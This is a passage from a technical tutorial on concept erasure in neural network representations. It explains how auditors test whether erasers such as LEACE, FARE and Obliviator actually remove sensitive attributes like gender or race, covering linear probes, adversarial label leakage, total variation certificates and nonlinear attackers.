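Refitting with regularisation brings back some of the differences. Suppose the classifier minimises its mean squared error plus the sum of its squared weights, with no penalty on the constant term. Its prediction for people with a = 1 is then 0.375 if the eraser set the second coordinate to zero, 0.417 after LEACE and 0.458 after SPLINCE. When the coordinates are larger, the classifier can produce the same score with smaller weights, so the penalty affects it less. Many software packages regularise by default, so an auditor should check the settings before relying on the theorem.

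Holstege and colleagues tested both situations in which the range can matter, by freezing the output layers of Llama language models and by refitting classifiers with a penalty on squared weights. They report that SPLINCE outperformed the baselines on the biographies and on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, while largely preserving information about the main task. An audit of a fixed classifier should name the eraser as well as the concept, because a result for LEACE does not carry over to SPLINCE even when both pass the same linear probe.

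### The random-direction control

Almost any edit to a network's vectors changes its outputs. The control separates the change caused by removing the concept from the change that removing anything would cause.

On the four clusters, a random erasure can appear to work better than LEACE. LEACE changes nothing, so the head that accepts people with x₁ + x₂ > 1 keeps its gap of 50 points. Deleting a random direction projects the points onto a randomly oriented line through the origin. For half of all orientations, the head still accepts everyone who started at (1, 1) and nobody else, so the gap remains 50 points. For the other half, no score exceeds 1 and the head rejects everybody. The average gap falls to 25 points, although the erasure did not target Z. The effect would normally be much smaller in BERT, where the deletion removes one direction out of 768 instead of one out of two.

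Belrose and colleagues used such a control in *LEACE*, in an experiment on how much language models rely on parts of speech. They erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer while the models' weights stayed fixed, then measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. In the control, they drew a new random subspace for each batch of text, with as many dimensions as the concept, erased it and averaged the results.

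| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Random erasure barely affected the models, so the loss of a few arbitrary dimensions does not explain the damage from LEACE. SAL removed the same concept but did far more harm. With SAL, LLaMA 7B had a higher error than the 2.90 bits obtained by predicting each token from its frequency alone. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to damage to other useful features, and conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

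The control has to remove about as many dimensions as the eraser does. In a related experiment on BERT, Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses. Their control removed 18 random dimensions, one for each part-of-speech tag. LEACE removed 17, but INLP removed 360, so the control provides little evidence about whether INLP's effects came from the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also note that INLP introduces random modifications, and they use more targeted erasers for such experiments.

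A control that removes the same number of random directions may not be enough. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space carries, on average, 1/768 of the total variance, while the concept's direction may carry much more. In that case, concept erasure moves the vectors further than the control does, and the distance alone could explain a larger change in the classifier's decisions. A second control can remove enough random directions to move the vectors equally far.

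### Probe scores and biased decisions

Running the head takes little effort, but auditors often have only a published probe score. If the best linear rule barely predicts Z, the 4ε bound rules out a large gap in the acceptance rates of a two-way linear head. But a high score doesn't show that a particular head is biased, because the head may not use the same directions as the probe. In the clusters, for example, a linear rule predicts Z with 75% accuracy, yet the head that uses only the first coordinate has no gap.

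Older studies also give little reason to rely on probe scores. Ravfogel and colleagues cite seven from 2021 to 2023 that compared bias in models' representations with bias in their predictions, and describe the correlation as relatively weak or inconsistent. These studies predate current models. They also cover a broader range of measures of bias in representations, so they do not show how well a carefully trained probe on erased vectors would predict a fixed head's decisions.

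The 2023 *LEACE* paper gives a more direct comparison because it reports results for two profession classifiers on the same erased biography vectors. Logistic probes for gender performed at chance on those vectors.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| On original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| On erased vectors, before refitting | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| On erased vectors, after refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 |

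The paper's description of the middle row is ambiguous. It refers to fitting a classifier on the erased vectors, but later reports the effect of "re-fitting" it, which implies that the earlier weights came from the original vectors. On that reading, erasure cut the fixed head's TPR gap by more than half and lowered its accuracy by two points. The correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting recovered less than one point of accuracy and nearly doubled the gap. The probe result was the same for both classifiers, so an auditor could not have used it to determine which one was less biased.

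Probe scores can also mislead about where in a network a concept matters. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the model's word predictions changed only mildly until layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11. Linear probes find parts of speech most easily in earlier layers, so an auditor who erased at the layer with the highest probe score would have seen little effect on the output.

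## Testing a classifier retrained on the erased representations

Most people who receive erased vectors will fit their own classifier. The sites that receive the hospital's embeddings want to detect pneumothorax and may have no interest in chest tubes, but their classifiers' predictions can reveal which patients have one. A dishonest site could deliberately choose categories that reveal tube status while using what looks like an ordinary linear classifier. An auditor should test for accidental and deliberate leakage separately.

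### An honest recipient

An honest recipient trains on the task label W and never uses Z. To test for accidental leakage, the auditor refits the task classifier on erased vectors, with the settings a recipient would use, and runs it on people whose data were not used to fit the eraser or the classifier. The auditor then counts how often each concept group receives each predicted label. The auditor needs no probe, because a predicted label takes only a few values. For each label, the best guess of Z is the group that receives it at the higher rate. The auditor scores these guesses by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy in the two groups, which is 50% if the labels reveal nothing about Z.

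The auditor should repeat the calculation with the true labels, because only leakage above that baseline comes from the classifier.

A classifier's predictions can reveal a lot about the concept even when the true labels reveal nothing about it. On the four clusters, suppose W = 1 for 60% of the people at (1, 1), 40% of those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 20% of those at (−1, −1). In both concept groups, 40% of people have W = 1, so W is independent of Z. A logistic regression fitted to W gives people at (1, 1) a probability of about 0.61 and everyone else a probability below 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, it predicts W = 1 for half the people with Z = 1 and nobody with Z = 0. Guessing Z from the predicted label is therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 50% from the true label.

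The cut-off causes this leak. LEACE removes the covariance between Z and every linear score, but the decision made by applying a cut-off to a score can still covary with Z. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that the gap in a yes/no classifier's acceptance rates equals the size of the covariance between its decision and Z, divided by the variance of Z. In the example, the covariance is 0.125 and the variance is 0.25, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

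If recipients may use different kinds of model, the auditor should refit several. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports results for logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees trained on processed census data from Alabama. One processing method, which removed only linear correlation with the sensitive attribute, worked best for the logistic regressions. The auditor may not need to refit for every eraser, because two linear erasers with the same kernel lead to identical predictions after an unregularised linear refit.

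### How processing can make a concept easier to predict

In the example, a logistic regression learns nothing about Z from the vectors. It gets 0.31 bits of V-information about Z when given the classifier's yes/no prediction instead, even though the classifier computed that prediction from the same vectors.

Shannon's mutual information cannot increase in this way. By the data-processing inequality, a function t of the vector X never has more mutual information with Z than X itself:

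I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

Any rule q for guessing Z from t(x) can also be used to guess Z from x, by computing t(x) first. Shannon's measure allows every possible rule, so it already counts this combined one, but V-information allows only the rules in V, which may not include it. For example, a logistic regression can't apply a cut-off and then fit a new probability to each side, but it can fit those probabilities if the cut-off has already been applied.

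Decryption helps the interceptor in Xu and colleagues' example in the same way. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict Shannon's theory, because processing makes existing information more usable without adding any. The four clusters already contained the full bit about Z before any processing.

### Two labels

Ravfogel and colleagues identified a case in which processing the representations does not help the reader recover the concept. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns thresholded linear models, which output only two probabilities. For a binary concept Z, such a model might give Z = 1 a probability of 75% on one side of a line and 25% on the other. The theorem states that if the V-information about Z is below ε for this family, it stays below ε when the reader sees only the predictions of a binary linear classifier.

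The proof shows that the combined rule is already in the family of thresholded linear models of the original vector. If someone guesses Z from the classifier's yes/no prediction alone, their guess either changes at the classifier's linear boundary or is constant. Both rules are in that family, so that person could have used either one without the classifier.

Equal group means do not satisfy the theorem's premise. Let δ be the higher of the two probabilities and a the accuracy of the best linear rule. With equal-sized groups, subtracting the best rule's loss from that of a constant guess gives

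V-information = (a − ½) · log₂(δ / (1 − δ))

The best linear rule on the four clusters is 75% accurate. With δ = 0.75, the thresholded V-information is 0.25 × log₂ 3, or about 0.40 bits, even though the group means are equal and an ordinary logistic regression has a V-information of zero. The theorem therefore does not rule out the leak in the example. To rely on the theorem, an auditor needs to know the accuracy of the best linear rule, which LEACE's guarantee does not limit.

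### Four labels

With more than two labels, a linear classifier can reveal a concept completely. A softmax classifier, the usual choice for several classes, computes one linear score per class, converts the scores into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest. For the four clusters, Ravfogel and colleagues' construction uses one class per quadrant, with these scores:

| Point | Z | x₁ + x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
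|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The highest score identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines Z. A logistic regression given the predicted class as four yes/no variables can therefore assign the true value of Z a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the V-information about Z is the full bit.

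The leak occurs when the classifier picks the highest score. The four scores are linear functions of the vector, so a logistic regression trained on them instead of the predicted class still learns nothing about Z. Because a linear probe can fail on the scores and succeed on the predicted class, an auditor should test the output that the recipient will publish.

Three labels would be enough here. If their scores are x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and a constant 1, the first label scores highest at (1, 1), the second at (−1, −1) and the third at the other two points.

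Theorem 3.4 generalises the construction. It assumes that a set of linear boundaries divides the space into regions and that all examples in a region have the same value of Z. Under that assumption, a softmax classifier exists whose labels reveal almost the full bit about Z, even if the vectors are linearly guarded. The theorem does not show that training on an ordinary task would produce such a classifier.

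### A recipient who chooses the labels

A recipient who wants to leak the concept can deliberately look for such labels. Suppose the hospital allows partner sites to train only linear classifiers and export only predicted categories. A site that knows tube status for its own patients could define four "triage groups" so that group membership reveals whether a patient has a tube. Anyone who knows which groups mean "tube" could then infer tube status from the predicted categories.

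To test for this, the auditor trains the classifier and the reader together. The classifier is a softmax classifier with as many outputs as the recipient may use, and the reader is a logistic regression that predicts Z from those outputs. Both train on Z. Picking the highest score has no useful gradient, so the auditor gives the reader the softmax probabilities during training and the single predicted class when scoring held-out people.

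Ravfogel and colleagues ran both tests on the biographies. They reduced BERT's vectors to 256 dimensions and erased gender with RLACE, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender and a projection to make that classifier fail. Logistic regressions trained on the erased vectors then predicted gender less than 2% better than always guessing the more common gender.

Their two-label experiment used 15 randomly chosen pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse. For each pair, they estimated the V-information about gender in three sources: the original vectors, the labels of an ordinary profession classifier trained on erased vectors, and two adversarial labels trained to reveal gender. The original vectors revealed a lot for some values of δ. The adversarial labels revealed less. They still revealed some, which the team attributes to RLACE not generalising perfectly to new data. The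 ordinary profession labels revealed much less than the adversarial ones.

The team then trained adversarial classifiers with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 labels. With 4 to 8 labels, the classifier recovered almost all the gender information from vectors on which a direct linear probe had nearly failed.

These experiments are stronger evidence about dishonest recipients than about honest ones. The experiment with up to 64 labels used only adversarial labels, and the team cautions that common classifiers don't necessarily leak just because one that leaks exists. An honest classifier with 28 professions might reveal much less than an adversarial one with eight labels, but it may still treat men and women differently, as the refitted profession classifier did after LEACE.

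The adversarial test matters when rules or software restrict recipients to linear classifiers. A recipient who is free to train any network on the vectors does not need to disguise the concept as labels, because the test's two stages together form a neural network with one small hidden layer.

### A limit that covers every classifier

An auditor who cannot predict which classifiers recipients will train needs a limit that holds for all classifiers. The total variation distance between two groups' vectors provides one. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible vectors, between the share of one group that falls in the set and the share of the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for groups that never share a vector.

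A yes/no classifier accepts one particular set of vectors, so the gap between its acceptance rates cannot exceed this distance. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, combine results from earlier work to express the limit in terms of the best possible adversary:

gap ≤ total variation distance = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1

The argument is the same as for the 4ε bound for linear heads. The classifier doesn't have to be linear, since the best adversary may now use any rule, and the groups don't have to be the same size, since we use balanced accuracy.

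The distance also limits how much a classifier's labels can reveal about Z, even when there are many labels. Each label is computed from the vector, so any rule for guessing Z from the label is also a rule for guessing Z from the vector, and its balanced accuracy cannot exceed that of the best adversary. If the best adversary reaches 55%, guessing Z from a classifier's 64 labels cannot exceed 55% either, however the classifier assigns them.

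On the four clusters, the distance between the groups' vectors is 1, because no point contains people from both groups. A small network can therefore accept everyone with Z = 1 and nobody with Z = 0. That is a gap of 1, twice the largest that a linear head can produce. For TPR gaps, the auditor needs the distance among qualified people only.

### Why a probe gives only a lower bound

The formula requires the best adversary's accuracy, but a probe gives the accuracy of only one adversary. A probe with 55% balanced accuracy shows that the distance is at least 0.10, but a better classifier might show that it is much larger. According to *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), the shortfall is exactly twice the probe's excess error. If the best possible accuracy were 65%, for example, the true distance would be 0.30, and the probe would underestimate it by 0.20.

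*FADE* (2025), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, uses the formula in the other direction. It argues that if the discriminator, a network trained to detect the concept, cannot exceed 55% accuracy, the distance is at most 0.1. It treats accuracies near 50% in its experiments as a sign of effective removal. The inference is valid only if no classifier could do better than the trained discriminator.

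Even the lower bound must allow for chance. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) shows how to use any classifier with a cut-off to derive a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence. By a rough calculation, a balanced accuracy of 55% on 1,000 held-out people from each group supports a total variation distance of at least 0.06 with 95% confidence.

Treating the lower bound as an upper bound can lead to large errors. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) tested three methods that train an encoder against an adversary on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income. With one of them, MaxEnt-ARL, adversaries from the family used in training were 50.00% accurate, but an adversary from outside that family reached 85.18% after a simple preprocessing step. With another, LAFTR, a larger network raised the accuracy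 from 72.05% to 84.58%.

### Certificates and what they cost

A certificate is an upper bound on the gap that any downstream classifier can have. Computing one requires knowing how each group's vectors are distributed, and a sample reveals little about a distribution in hundreds of dimensions. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, show that a finite sample is enough when the vectors carry a finite amount of information about the original features, as measured by chi-squared mutual information. Adding random noise to the vectors can achieve this. LEACE adds no noise, so its outputs generally don't meet the condition when its inputs vary continuously.

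*FARE* limits the information by allowing only a finite number of vectors. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same vector. The best adversary predicts, for each cell, the group that has the larger share of its members there. Jovanović and colleagues count the groups in each cell on held-out data and allow for sampling error. The resulting limit holds for every classifier with 95% confidence, without assumptions about the data's distribution.

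On the four clusters, a tree that splits only on x₁ creates two cells, each with equal numbers from both groups. The true distance is then zero, but recipients lose all information about x₂. The sampling allowance also makes the certificate loose. With 1,000 people per cell, the certificate would be about 7 percentage points or more even if the sample were perfectly balanced.

In one of Jovanović and colleagues' tests on health data, a downstream network had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, and the certificate was 39.1. They trained 24 more classifiers on the same vectors, half of them to maximize unfairness, and every gap stayed below the certificate. Some of the classifiers trained for accuracy were more unfair than the original network, so an audit that used only that network would have understated the gap that can arise even when no one is trying to be unfair. Restricting the encoder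 to cells lowered the best achievable task accuracy by up to 1.5% in their main experiments. When they reused the vectors for other health tasks, some certificates were too loose to be of much use, including one of 0.73 for vectors on which the measured gap was at most 0.20.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* keeps the vectors continuous. It trains a separate encoder for each group, so the data holder must know Z for everyone whose data it encodes. Both encoders are normalising flows, networks whose steps can all be reversed. Because the steps are reversible, the data holder can compute exactly how likely each group is to produce a given vector, if the distribution of the original data is known. The best adversary guesses the more likely group, so its accuracy can be calculated from these likelihoods.

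On the Adult data, the method limited any adversary's accuracy to 61.12%, which means a gap of at most 22 percentage points. The strongest adversary that Balunović and colleagues report reached 59.56%. Task accuracy was 84.43%, compared with about 86% for the three adversarially trained methods. Task accuracy can fall much more when the task and the concept are closely related. On a crime dataset, reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered it from 85% to 69%.

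This certificate's weak point is that it depends on the distribution of the original data, which the developer usually has to estimate. An error in the estimate can make the true distance larger than the certified one, and Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that they often cannot calculate by how much. None of the adversaries they trained exceeded their bounds, but this too is only evidence from probes.

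FRG, introduced by Luo and colleagues, lets the developer choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level in advance. It trains an encoder and an adversary against it, then tests the adversary on held-out data. If the upper confidence limit on the adversary's gap is too high, FRG returns no encoder. In experiments on three datasets, it kept the gap within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, as intended, while *FARE*'s certificates were often several times larger than the limit. FRG avoids that looseness by assuming that the trained adversary is the best possible one, so its guarantee accounts for sampling error but not for a poorly trained adversary.

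Some recent guarantees cover all classifiers only under idealised conditions. Simai and colleagues prove that no adversary could recover the concept from their autoencoder's vectors if the vectors were exactly independent of it, but say that training on a finite sample may not achieve this independence. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) converts each vector into many nonlinear features and removes the directions in which the groups' average features differ. Its guarantee for all classifiers assumes an affine model of the population.

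The four clusters show why that assumption matters. In its simplest form, *KINDER* makes the groups' average features equal, so the midpoint between the two Z = 1 points is the same as the midpoint between the two Z = 0 points. The four points then form a parallelogram with the same value of Z at opposite corners. This is the original arrangement in a different shape, and a small network still recovers Z every time.

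A developer can also accept a narrower guarantee. The method in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) leaves the sensitive attribute in the vectors and limits only what logistic classifiers can extract. The four clusters would show zero leakage on such a test if it used log loss, so the guarantee is useful only if the data holder can control which models recipients train.

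The hospital's most dependable option would be to sort its image embeddings into cells, as *FARE* does, and release only each patient's cell. However, the main experiments with *FARE*, *Fair Normalizing Flows* and FRG used tabular personal data, such as income and health records, so they give little indication of how much diagnostic information would survive if the hospital sorted its embeddings into few enough cells to get a useful certificate.

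## Testing an attacker who trains nonlinear classifiers

Most erasers have no certificate that covers every classifier. Without one, the auditor has to run the attack and measure how much it recovers to find out what one of the hospital's partner sites could infer about other patients' chest tubes.

### Running the attack

1. Freeze the eraser, so that nothing about it changes once testing begins.
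2. Take people whose data played no part in fitting the eraser and divide them into three sets. Keep all of one person's records in the same set.
3. Erase everyone's vectors. On the first set, train new classifiers from several families to predict Z, with several settings and random starting points for each.
4. Choose the classifier that does best on the second set and report its accuracy on the third.
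5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the original vectors, and calculate the accuracy of always guessing the more common value of Z.

The classifier families should work in different ways. A neural network learns its own features. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. The boundary can curve if the SVM uses a kernel, which measures the similarity between vectors. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each person the most common label among the most similar people in its training data. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.

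Testing the attackers on the original vectors shows whether they can recover gender before erasure. Networks do so with 99.4% accuracy on BERT's biography vectors, so a drop to 55% after erasure is informative. If they had reached only 60% before erasure, a low score afterwards might just reflect poor training.

The accuracy of the majority guess varies by dataset, so an attacker's accuracy has to be compared with it. DIAL-SENTIMENT and DIAL-MENTION are collections of tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, and researchers use these labels as a stand-in for the author's race. The majority guess is right 63.1% of the time on DIAL-SENTIMENT and 50.1% on DIAL-MENTION. An attacker with 63% accuracy therefore does no better than the majority guess on DIAL-SENTIMENT, but about 13 percentage points better on DIAL-MENTION.

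Choosing the best attacker on data separate from the test set avoids a false alarm. Suppose ten attackers guess Z at random for 1,000 people, half of whom have Z = 1. Each attacker's accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the highest of the ten accuracies would average about 52.4% if their errors were independent.

Akbari and colleagues found a case in which testing with neural networks alone would have wrongly passed an eraser. They trained the eraser in one pass and attacked its output with networks and SVMs. The networks did no better than chance, but an SVM with a sharply curved boundary reached about 80% accuracy. When the team reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks did about as well as the SVM.

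An attacker who knows the eraser can also try to undo it. Simai and colleagues tested this on methods that alter a language model's vectors for toxic prompts to resemble those for harmless ones. After one such method, MiMiC, newly trained classifiers identified the toxic prompts with 71.3% accuracy. Inverting MiMiC before training raised the accuracy to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on unaltered vectors. An invertible map removes no information, so an ideal attacker would gain nothing from inverting it, but these classifiers gained almost 14 points. If the eraser is invertible, the auditor should therefore invert it before training classifiers.

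### Why the attacker must move last

Some erasers train an encoder against their own adversary. The adversary learns to predict Z from the encoder's vectors, and the encoder learns to prevent this. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy is often close to chance, and a developer may be tempted to report it as an audit result.

The training adversary's accuracy describes one set of adversary weights, which the encoder has already adapted to. After release, the eraser is fixed, but the attacker can adapt to it. The auditor therefore needs to know the highest accuracy that any attacker can reach on the frozen eraser's output, and the training adversary's accuracy cannot be higher than that.

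The four clusters show how large the difference can be. The earlier network with two hidden units always predicts Z correctly, using the rule that Z = 1 when |x₁ + x₂| is greater than 1. An encoder can defeat it by rotating the plane by 45 degrees. The points with Z = 1 move to (0, √2) and (0, −√2), and those with Z = 0 move to (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0). Now |x₁ + x₂| equals √2 at all four points, so the network always predicts Z = 1 and is right half the time. But the rotation removes no information about Z, because a new network of the same size can compute |x₂|, which is √2 for Z = 1 and 0 for Z = 0, and recover Z every time.

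Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, observed this with real text. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the network's internal vectors. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. Its accuracy reached 56.0%, and rose to 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

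They found the same pattern with other tasks and attributes. In every row of this table, the training adversary ended near 50%.

| Task | Attribute | New attacker, no adversarial training | New attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
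| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but far less than the adversary's own score implied. Overfitting does not explain the gap. If the encoder had removed the attribute only from the tweets it trained on, attackers would have predicted it from those tweets no better than chance. But attackers trained on 90% of those tweets predicted the attribute in the remaining 10% with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy.

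Stronger training adversaries helped only in part. In the sentiment task, training against five adversaries at once lowered the new attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn sentiment at all. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, giving the adversary a larger hidden layer made the leak worse.

These were small recurrent networks, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current erasers. But its cause applies to any eraser that adapts to an adversary, and Elazar and Goldberg's advice to verify the result with an attacker trained separately, preferably on unseen data, still holds.

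### Defeating one kind of nonlinear attacker

Training the attacker after erasure is not enough if the attacker comes only from the family of classifiers that the eraser was built to defeat. Kernel methods illustrate this. They fit a linear classifier to nonlinear features of a vector, such as squares and products of its coordinates, and the choice of kernel determines those features.

The theorem about equal means also applies to these features. If both groups have the same average value of every feature, a logistic regression fitted to the features learns nothing about Z. On the original four clusters, a kernel that includes products would reveal Z through x₁x₂, so an eraser would have to equalise the average of x₁x₂ too, and an attacker with other features might still succeed.

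Suppose Z = 1 at the four corners (±1, ±1), and Z = 0 at four new points, (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). All eight points are equally common.

| Feature | Average for Z = 1 | Average for Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁² and x₂² | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁²x₂² | 1 | 0 |

A logistic regression that uses all features up to the second degree learns nothing about Z. With fourth-degree features, it can recover Z exactly, because x₁²x₂² is 1 for everyone with Z = 1 and 0 for everyone else. A small network can do the same by computing |x₁| + |x₂|, which is 2 at the corners and about 1.41 at the other points.

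In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether protection against one kernel also protects against others. They used word vectors from GloVe, an older system that assigns one vector to each word, and labeled each word by whether it is associated with men or women. Before erasure, classifiers using each of the kernels they tried predicted the label with over 99% accuracy.

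Their eraser works in a kernel's feature space, approximated with 1,024 features. It finds the direction whose removal most hinders a linear classifier in that space. Downstream users need ordinary word vectors, so the team then trained a network to reproduce the effect of the removal in the original space. Attackers worked on the network's output.

| Kernel used for erasure | Attack with the same kernel and settings | Attack with the same kernel, other settings | Attack with a one-hidden-layer network |
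|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

A polynomial kernel has settings for its degree, its scale and an added constant. Changing only these settings raised the attacker's accuracy from 59% to 98%. The network reached 97% whichever kernel or combination of kernels the team had erased. Even the protection against the same kernel was uneven, since the 59% is an average with a standard deviation of 15 points.

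Ravfogel and colleagues explained that a different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, computes different features. Preventing a linear classifier from separating gender in one set of features does not necessarily prevent it in another. They concluded that protecting against a diverse set of nonlinear adversaries remained an open problem.

### Erasers designed for independence

More recent erasers aim for full independence rather than relying on a particular adversary. The goal is for the vectors to have the same distribution for every value of Z. That would defeat every classifier that sees only the vector, though not necessarily an attacker who also knows the task label.

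To train such an eraser, a developer needs a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. One choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them:

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 0 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The usual measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two vectors and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With this kernel, the MMD of two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

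On the four clusters, the two points in each group are 2√2 apart and every point is 2 away from both points in the other group, so the formula gives MMD² = (1 − exp(−2/σ²))². With σ = 1 this is about 0.75, so the measure easily detects a dependence that a logistic probe misses. With σ = 10 it is about 0.0004, which sampling noise could hide. The theory holds for any σ, but a developer with limited data has to choose a suitable σ.

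**Density matching.** *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which projects vectors onto a fixed number of dimensions. It trains the projection to minimise the MMD between the groups' projected vectors, using a sum of five Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. On the four clusters, LEOPARD could keep only the first coordinate, which is independent of Z. Keeping the diagonal direction instead would put Z = 0 at the centre and Z = 1 at the two ends.

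The method assumes that the information about the concept lies in a linear subspace, which a projection can delete. If the network encodes the concept in a more complicated way, the projection has to delete many dimensions, along with any other information they contain. Saillenfest and Lemberger also found that density matching removed strong linear signals poorly, so their better version applies a form of LEACE first.

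On BERT's biography vectors, this version lowered gender accuracy to 54.1% when it kept 50 of the 768 dimensions, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions left profession accuracy at 65.5% and gender accuracy at 55.9%. On a balanced set of tweets, keeping only 15 dimensions lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%, and an attacker still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy.

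All the attackers in these tests were networks from scikit-learn, a software library. Simai and colleagues warn that the library's default network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, can understate leakage. The low gender scores would be more convincing if SVMs or nearest-neighbour classifiers had also produced them.

Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a series of small networks. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between functions of the vector and functions of Z. With a Gaussian kernel for the vector and a suitable kernel for Z, the true HSIC is zero only if the vector and Z are independent. For a concept with two values, HSIC is the MMD² multiplied by a constant.

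Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps. First, it trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between the encoder's output and Z while keeping the HSIC between the output and the original vectors high. If the developer has task labels, the encoder is also trained to keep its output dependent on them. Second, among functions of the output that have zero covariance with Z, Obliviator finds those that covary most with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

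The method uses rounds because the two goals conflict. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without them, both gender and profession accuracy fell at first, then levelled off before the erasure was complete. The full method reduced their attackers to chance accuracy, but it solves a difficult optimisation problem numerically, and they say a closed-form guarantee for nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

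The loss in task accuracy depends heavily on the data. In one experiment with a balanced set of tweets, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. The team then skewed the data so that 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Reducing race accuracy to 55% now lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss of accuracy to the skewed sample, which biases the estimate of the HSIC. Some of the loss is unavoidable if the test data have the same skew. A classifier whose input is independent of dialect must label the same share of tweets happy in both dialect groups, although the true shares are 80% and 20%. Any such classifier therefore gets at least 30% of the tweets wrong.

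The loss of profession information also depends on the model that produced the vectors. Obliviator preserved more of this information in vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than in BERT's. When it could use profession labels, it reduced gender accuracy to chance with only a mild loss of profession information. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off between erasing gender and preserving profession partly reflects how a particular model mixes the two, rather than a necessary link between them.

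Simai and colleagues also use HSIC to remove the concept but preserve everything else differently, with a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns each vector X into a shorter code T, and recipients get only T. A decoder tries to reconstruct X from T and the person's true value of Z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between T and Z. Because the decoder receives Z separately, T does not need to contain it.

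The reason for using reconstruction comes from a short calculation with Shannon's measures, in which H is uncertainty and I is mutual information. Since T is computed from X, adding Z to X reveals nothing more about T, so

I(X; T) = I(X, Z; T) = I(Z; T) + I(X; T | Z)

If T is independent of Z, the first term on the right is zero. Expanding the other term gives

I(X; T) = H(X | Z) − H(X | T, Z)

The data determine H(X | Z), and H(X | T, Z) is zero when X can be reconstructed perfectly from T and Z. A code T that is independent of Z and allows this reconstruction therefore keeps as much information about X as any code independent of Z can.

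On the four clusters, x₁ is such a code, because a decoder that also knows Z can recover x₂, which equals x₁ when Z = 1 and −x₁ when Z = 0. The protection comes entirely from the code's independence from Z. Good reconstruction shows that the code has kept useful information, but it is not evidence that Z is gone.

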